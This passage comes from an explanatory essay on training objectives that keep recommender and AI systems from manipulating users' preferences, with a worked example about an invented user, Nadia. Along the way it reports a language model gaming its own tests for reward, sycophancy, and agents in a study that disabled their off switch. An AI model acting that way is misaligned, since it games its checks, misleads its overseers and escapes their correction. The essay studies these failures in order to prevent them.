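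3. To test a new recommender, the network predicts a choice from its list, adds that choice to the history as if it had happened, and repeats.

The designers then name some *safe shifts*, changes in preferences that they trust not to be harmful, and measure how far the recommender departs from them:

D = Σₜ E[xₜ · uₜ − xₜ · sₜ]

Here xₜ is the item the user chooses at step t, uₜ is their preferences at that step, sₜ is the preferences they would have had under the safe shift, and E means the average. Multiplying an item by a set of preferences gives the engagement the item would get from a user with those preferences. D is large when users engage with their items mainly because the recommender has changed their preferences. In Bob's case, every conspiracy video after his conversion would add 200, the difference between his two scores for it.

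Carroll and colleagues use two safe shifts, one in which preferences stay as they were at the start and one in which they drift naturally, as they would under random recommendations. Subtracting a third of the D for each shift from engagement averages three scores for the same items, based on the user's current, initial and naturally drifted preferences.

They tested this on simulated users in ten-step sessions. Users chose less randomly when their preferences were in either of two regions, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving them there. Without a penalty, the planner concentrated users in one region, while random recommendations let them drift toward the other. The table gives the results for recommenders trained on users whose preferences changed by rules the researchers knew.

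| Preferences used to score the items | Short-sighted, no penalty | Planner, no penalty | Short-sighted, penalty | Planner, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Naturally drifted | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Combined | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

The penalty reduced the planner's engagement by 30 percent, but the penalised planner chose items that users would have liked with their original preferences, which the unpenalised planner did not. The combined score also rose from 6.33 to 16.05, though this is weaker evidence of a benefit because the penalised planner trained on that score. The penalised planner got less engagement than the short-sighted recommender with no penalty, so a company interested only in engagement would do better to give up planning than to plan with this penalty.

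A real company wouldn't know the true rules. When the planner trained on the network's predictions instead, the penalised version still scored 15.52 on the combined measure. The network was less reliable for evaluating planners. Its estimate of the combined score for the unpenalised planner trained this way was 7.17, but the true score was 3.36. The estimates ranked the planners correctly, but a company that required a score of 5 would have wrongly approved the unpenalised one. Carroll and colleagues also set up the simulation so that a planner would manipulate users, and they expect real people to change in more complicated ways.

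### Eight objectives for one person

The 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues compares real-time reward with seven other objectives. The eight objectives differ mostly in which version of a person scores the system. The example of an invented user, Nadia, shows how a system would act under each objective with someone whose attitudes fall faster than they rise.

Nadia can be suspicious of the other party, undecided or trusting. One hostile post lowers her by one level. Raising her by one level takes two friendly posts with no hostile post between them. Neutral news leaves her where she is and counts as doing nothing. She scores posts as follows:

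| | Hostile post | Neutral news | Friendly post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious Nadia | +3 | 0 | −3 |
| Undecided Nadia | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Trusting Nadia | −3 | 0 | +3 |

The two ends give the same reward, so any preference for suspicion must come from the difference in how fast people move toward each end. The next table gives the best policy for a session of ten posts.

| Objective | What counts | Nadia starts undecided | Nadia starts suspicious |
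|---|---|---|---|
| Present self (real-time reward) | Her score for each post when she sees it | Hostile | Hostile |
| Final self | Her scores for all ten posts, as she is at the end | Hostile or friendly | Hostile or friendly |
| Initial self | Her scores for all ten posts, as she was at the start | Neutral | Hostile |
| Naturally drifting self | Her scores as she would have been without the feed | Neutral | Hostile |
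| Constrained | Present self, but her attitude must develop as it would without the feed | Neutral | Hostile |
| Short-horizon | Her present score for the next post only | Neutral | Hostile |
| Privileged self | The scores of whichever Nadia the designer chooses | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| Unambiguously desirable influence | Every version must score the session at least as high as doing nothing | Neutral | Neutral |

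If Nadia starts undecided, the present-self objective gives 26 points for hostile posts, 22 for friendly ones and 10 for neutral news. If friendly posts changed her mind as fast as hostile ones do now, and hostile posts as slowly as friendly ones, the first two scores would swap. The final-self objective gives 30 points for either push, because once Nadia has changed, she approves of every post that changed her. The slower, friendly push then scores as well as the hostile one unless the session is too short to complete it. With a single post, only the hostile push can be completed.

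Carroll and colleagues think the final-self objective permits even more manipulation than the present-self one. They compare it to the usual way of training language models on human ratings, which can reward sycophancy because people rate a reply after reading it.

The paper proposes its own objective, unambiguously desirable influence, which allows a policy only if every version of the person that the system could produce rates it at least as highly as inaction. Among the allowed policies, the system must choose one for which no alternative is better for one version without being worse for another. This would permit influence that all three Nadias welcomed, such as a correction that each of them preferred to neutral news. But the versions often disagree so much that only inaction is allowed, as with Bob and Diana. Each of the other seven objectives can, in some situations, leave at least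 one version of a person worse off than if the system didn't exist.

Of the eight objectives, only the privileged-self objective could reliably lead Nadia back from suspicion to trust, and only if the designer has decided that the trusting version of her is right.

### Reward lock-in

Scoring everything by a person's initial preferences can give the system an incentive to prevent those preferences from changing, even though it seems to remove any incentive to change them. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Suppose Nadia is suspicious when the feed learns her preferences, and a long talk with a friend later makes her undecided. The feed still scores hostile posts at +3, so it shows her another one, which makes her suspicious again.

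If Nadia had started out trusting and a quarrel had made her undecided, the feed would need two friendly posts to restore her trust. The same objective is therefore better at keeping her suspicious than at keeping her trusting. Asking for her preferences again every month may not help, because if she had become suspicious, she would ask for more hostile posts.

The initial-self objective can also push people away from their initial state. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. His AI assistant can motivate him to write, but once he becomes a poet, he hates it. An assistant that optimizes only for his original ambition will make him a poet and keep him one, however miserable he becomes.

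People sometimes want an assistant to hold them to an earlier decision, as when someone with health problems asks it to refuse all their future requests for fast food. Lock-in is easier to defend here because the person asked for it, whereas Nadia never asked the feed to keep her suspicious.

### Removing credit for effects that run through the user

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm through deliberate action. A person's political beliefs might be an example. Farquhar et al. train the system as if its actions could not affect the delicate part, so they avoid choosing between versions of a person.

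In Kasirzadeh and Evans's diagram, a *path-specific objective* keeps the direct path from a recommendation to a click and removes the path that runs through the user's opinions. The designer scores each action by the reward it would bring if the user's opinions developed as they would after some default action. The designer can estimate those opinions by simulating a trusted policy, by using a rule for how opinions usually change, or by holding them at their current value. If the calculation uses the opinions Bob would have after the default action, every conspiracy video scores −100 and the system gains nothing by converting him.

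A system with a path-specific objective can still take advantage of a change that it would not cause itself. Suppose an agent gets 10 points for reaching an ice cream before it melts and 1 point for reaching it afterward, and a person is blocking the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and gets 10 points. An agent with a path-specific objective takes the long way and gets 1 point, but it takes the short path if the person falls into the river for some other reason. Similarly, a feed with this kind of objective would not make Nadia suspicious, but it would show her hostile posts if someone else had made her suspicious.

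Farquhar and colleagues also tested a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which users became more interested in whatever they saw. The path-specific objective slowed the drift in preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy. Preferences still drifted because an accurate feed shows people the same topics repeatedly, and even random recommendations caused some drift. Removing the incentive is therefore safe only if the delicate part is also *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm.

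The method also needs a simulator or strong assumptions, because over more than one step, experiments alone can't separate the reward that comes through a person's opinions from the rest.

### Tests on language models

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) tests a related method that trains a system on the immediate result of each action plus an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The system never receives reward for what actually happens later, so it can't learn a plan whose benefit the overseer doesn't foresee.

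In one experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write tests that were trivial to pass, which earned it a high measured reward even though its code did badly on better tests. The new method produced better code, with a lower measured reward. Making a user suspicious today to get more clicks next week has the same two-step structure, though the experiment did not involve anyone's beliefs.

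The method can't prevent sycophancy, because a flattering reply earns its reward immediately. The system still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current action, so a lot depends on what the overseer approves of.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines one kind of automated overseer, a *preference model*, which scores replies during training. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out replies that could disempower users, sampled several replies to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used the preference model to select the highest-scoring one. Developers had trained this model to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, but it sometimes scored a potentially disempowering reply above one without that problem. The prompts were artificial, so the result doesn't show how often this happens in practice. The researchers suggest that people's short-term preferences may be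 the cause. If so, replacing users' clicks with a model of human preferences could still leave some reward for unwelcome influence.

### When natural drift is already tilted

Several of these methods treat natural drift as harmless, which is a problem if people drift in the direction they move most easily. In the worked calculation, a half-and-half feed left the average attitude at −1/3. A planner that made users equally suspicious would show no departure from natural drift if that feed were the baseline. The 2022 penalty reduces this problem by also counting initial preferences, but weighting the two baselines equally doesn't show which is better.

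Scoring by the naturally drifting self can even enlarge the tilt. Suppose that without the feed Nadia would have a 60 percent chance of being suspicious next week and a 40 percent chance of being undecided. The objective averages the scores of these two Nadias:

- hostile post: 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × (−1) = 1.4
- neutral news: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.4
- friendly post: 0.6 × (−3) + 0.4 × (−1) = −2.2

The feed shows her a hostile post, which makes her certain to become suspicious. It does this whenever her natural chance of becoming suspicious is above 40 percent, so it can make suspicion certain even when it was less likely than not. The constrained objective avoids this because it has to leave the chance at 60 percent.

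A defender of natural baselines can reply that growing suspicion is sometimes justified. If the other party's leaders have been taking bribes, a feed that keeps everyone at 0 is hiding evidence or arguing against it. An operator who picks the right level of trust for its users is also close to being a directed persuader. Limiting what the feed adds is a more modest goal, and a good one for a company that should not judge its users' politics.

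This reply is weaker when the platform helped create the drift. After years on an algorithmic feed, a person's "natural" drift includes the effects of every account they followed because of it. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, describe a similar problem with a car on a winding road. If the car did nothing, it would crash and spill any coffee inside, so a penalty that compares its actions with doing nothing would not count spilled coffee. They suggest a better default, such as following the road. For the feed in the worked calculation, a comparable default would be a mix with two-thirds friendly posts, which keeps the average at 0, but someone still has to decide that 0 is the right average.

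### Influence without an incentive

A system with nothing to gain from changing people can still leave them with the belief that is easier to reach. Suppose Nadia's feed has a short-horizon or path-specific objective and shows her neutral news while she is undecided. She also occasionally sees posts elsewhere, half hostile and half friendly. The first hostile post makes her suspicious, and she becomes trusting only if she sees two friendly posts before it, so she has a 75 percent chance of becoming suspicious first.

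Once she is suspicious, the feed shows her a hostile post at every step. She occasionally sees a friendly post from outside, but never the two in a row it would take to change her mind. If she becomes trusting instead, the next hostile post makes her undecided again. She eventually ends up suspicious for good, even though the outside posts are balanced and the feed was not designed to change her.

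The best defence of indifference is that it removes the most dangerous kind of influence, because a system with no incentive to change people has no incentive to search for their weak points. Farquhar and colleagues (2022) also suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think for themselves and are subject to many influences. Nadia is much easier to influence than most people, but her case is still a reason to measure what happens to users after the incentive is removed, and to penalise any remaining drift separately.

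Users can also protect themselves. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who deliberately ignore some recommendations to keep their opinions from drifting too far. If they update asymmetrically, they would have to know which way they move more easily and ignore more of the posts that push them that way. On the half-and-half feed in the worked calculation, skipping posts at random would leave the average at −1/3, while skipping half of the hostile posts would bring it back to 0.

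### Penalties that treat repair like harm

A more general approach subtracts a penalty for any large change:

total reward = task reward − λ × distance from the baseline

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, object that size says nothing about whether a change is good. A chemical plant that minimises the mass of its waste might choose a process that releases a little poison over one that releases a lot of oxygen. Similarly, moving Nadia from suspicious to undecided is as large a change as moving her the other way.

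Asymmetric updating makes this worse, because an equal penalty stops the push in the harder direction first. In the worked calculation, at a horizon of 100 steps, pushing a user to −0.8 gained 38 units and pushing them to +0.8 gained 26. A single penalty of 30 for either change would leave a gain of 8 for the hostile push and a loss of 4 for the friendly one, so the feed would still have an incentive to build suspicion but not trust. Stopping both pushes would take a penalty above 38 at this horizon and above 488 at a horizon of 1,000. Penalizing every step the user spends away from the baseline, as D does, avoids having to raise the penalty with the horizon.

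Finding the right λ by trial and error is also risky. Lindner and colleagues note that the useful range can be very small. An engineer who starts with a strong penalty and gradually weakens it may go straight from a system that does nothing to one that does harm.

A penalty can even give a system an incentive to undo its own repair. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a robot that earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken without the robot, so the robot is penalized for as long as the vase stays intact. Its best plan is to save the vase, collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. Similarly, a feed might earn a reward for correcting a false belief and then restore the belief to bring the user back to the baseline. With Nadia, the correction might take two posts and the reversal only one.

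To prevent this, Krakovna and colleagues compare each action with doing nothing at that step, rather than with having done nothing from the start. The penalty for a repair then applies once, and undoing the repair doesn't cancel it. To account for effects that appear later, their method also predicts what would follow from each option.

They also offer the best reply to the complaint that penalties treat repair like harm. Their measure, *relative reachability*, counts how much harder an action makes it to reach other states, and ignores anything it makes easier:

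d = average over all states of max(R_baseline − R_now, 0)

For Nadia, let R be 0.9ⁿ, where n is the number of posts needed to bring her to a given attitude. Moving her from undecided to trusting takes two posts, from suspicious to trusting takes four, and from suspicious to undecided takes two. The penalty is about 0.115 for moving her from undecided to suspicious, 0.063 for moving her from undecided to trusting, and 0.033 for moving her from suspicious back to undecided. The penalty is largest for the change that is easy to make and hard to reverse, even though the objective doesn't rank trust above suspicion.

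However, a change that is easy to reverse isn't necessarily good. If Nadia trusted a fraudulent charity, a true warning about it would incur the larger penalty. Ignoring gains can also be dangerous. In one test by Krakovna and colleagues, some agents penalised only for losses disabled their own off switch, while agents with the corresponding penalties for all changes did not. The researchers add that penalising all changes makes it harder for an agent to do good.

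Relative reachability also requires an estimate of how many steps it takes to get from any state to any other. Krakovna and colleagues could calculate this in small grid worlds, but the exact method is impractical for anything more complex. For real users, an engineer would need a learned model of how attitudes change. If that model underestimated how hard suspicion is to reverse, the penalty for making users suspicious would be too low.
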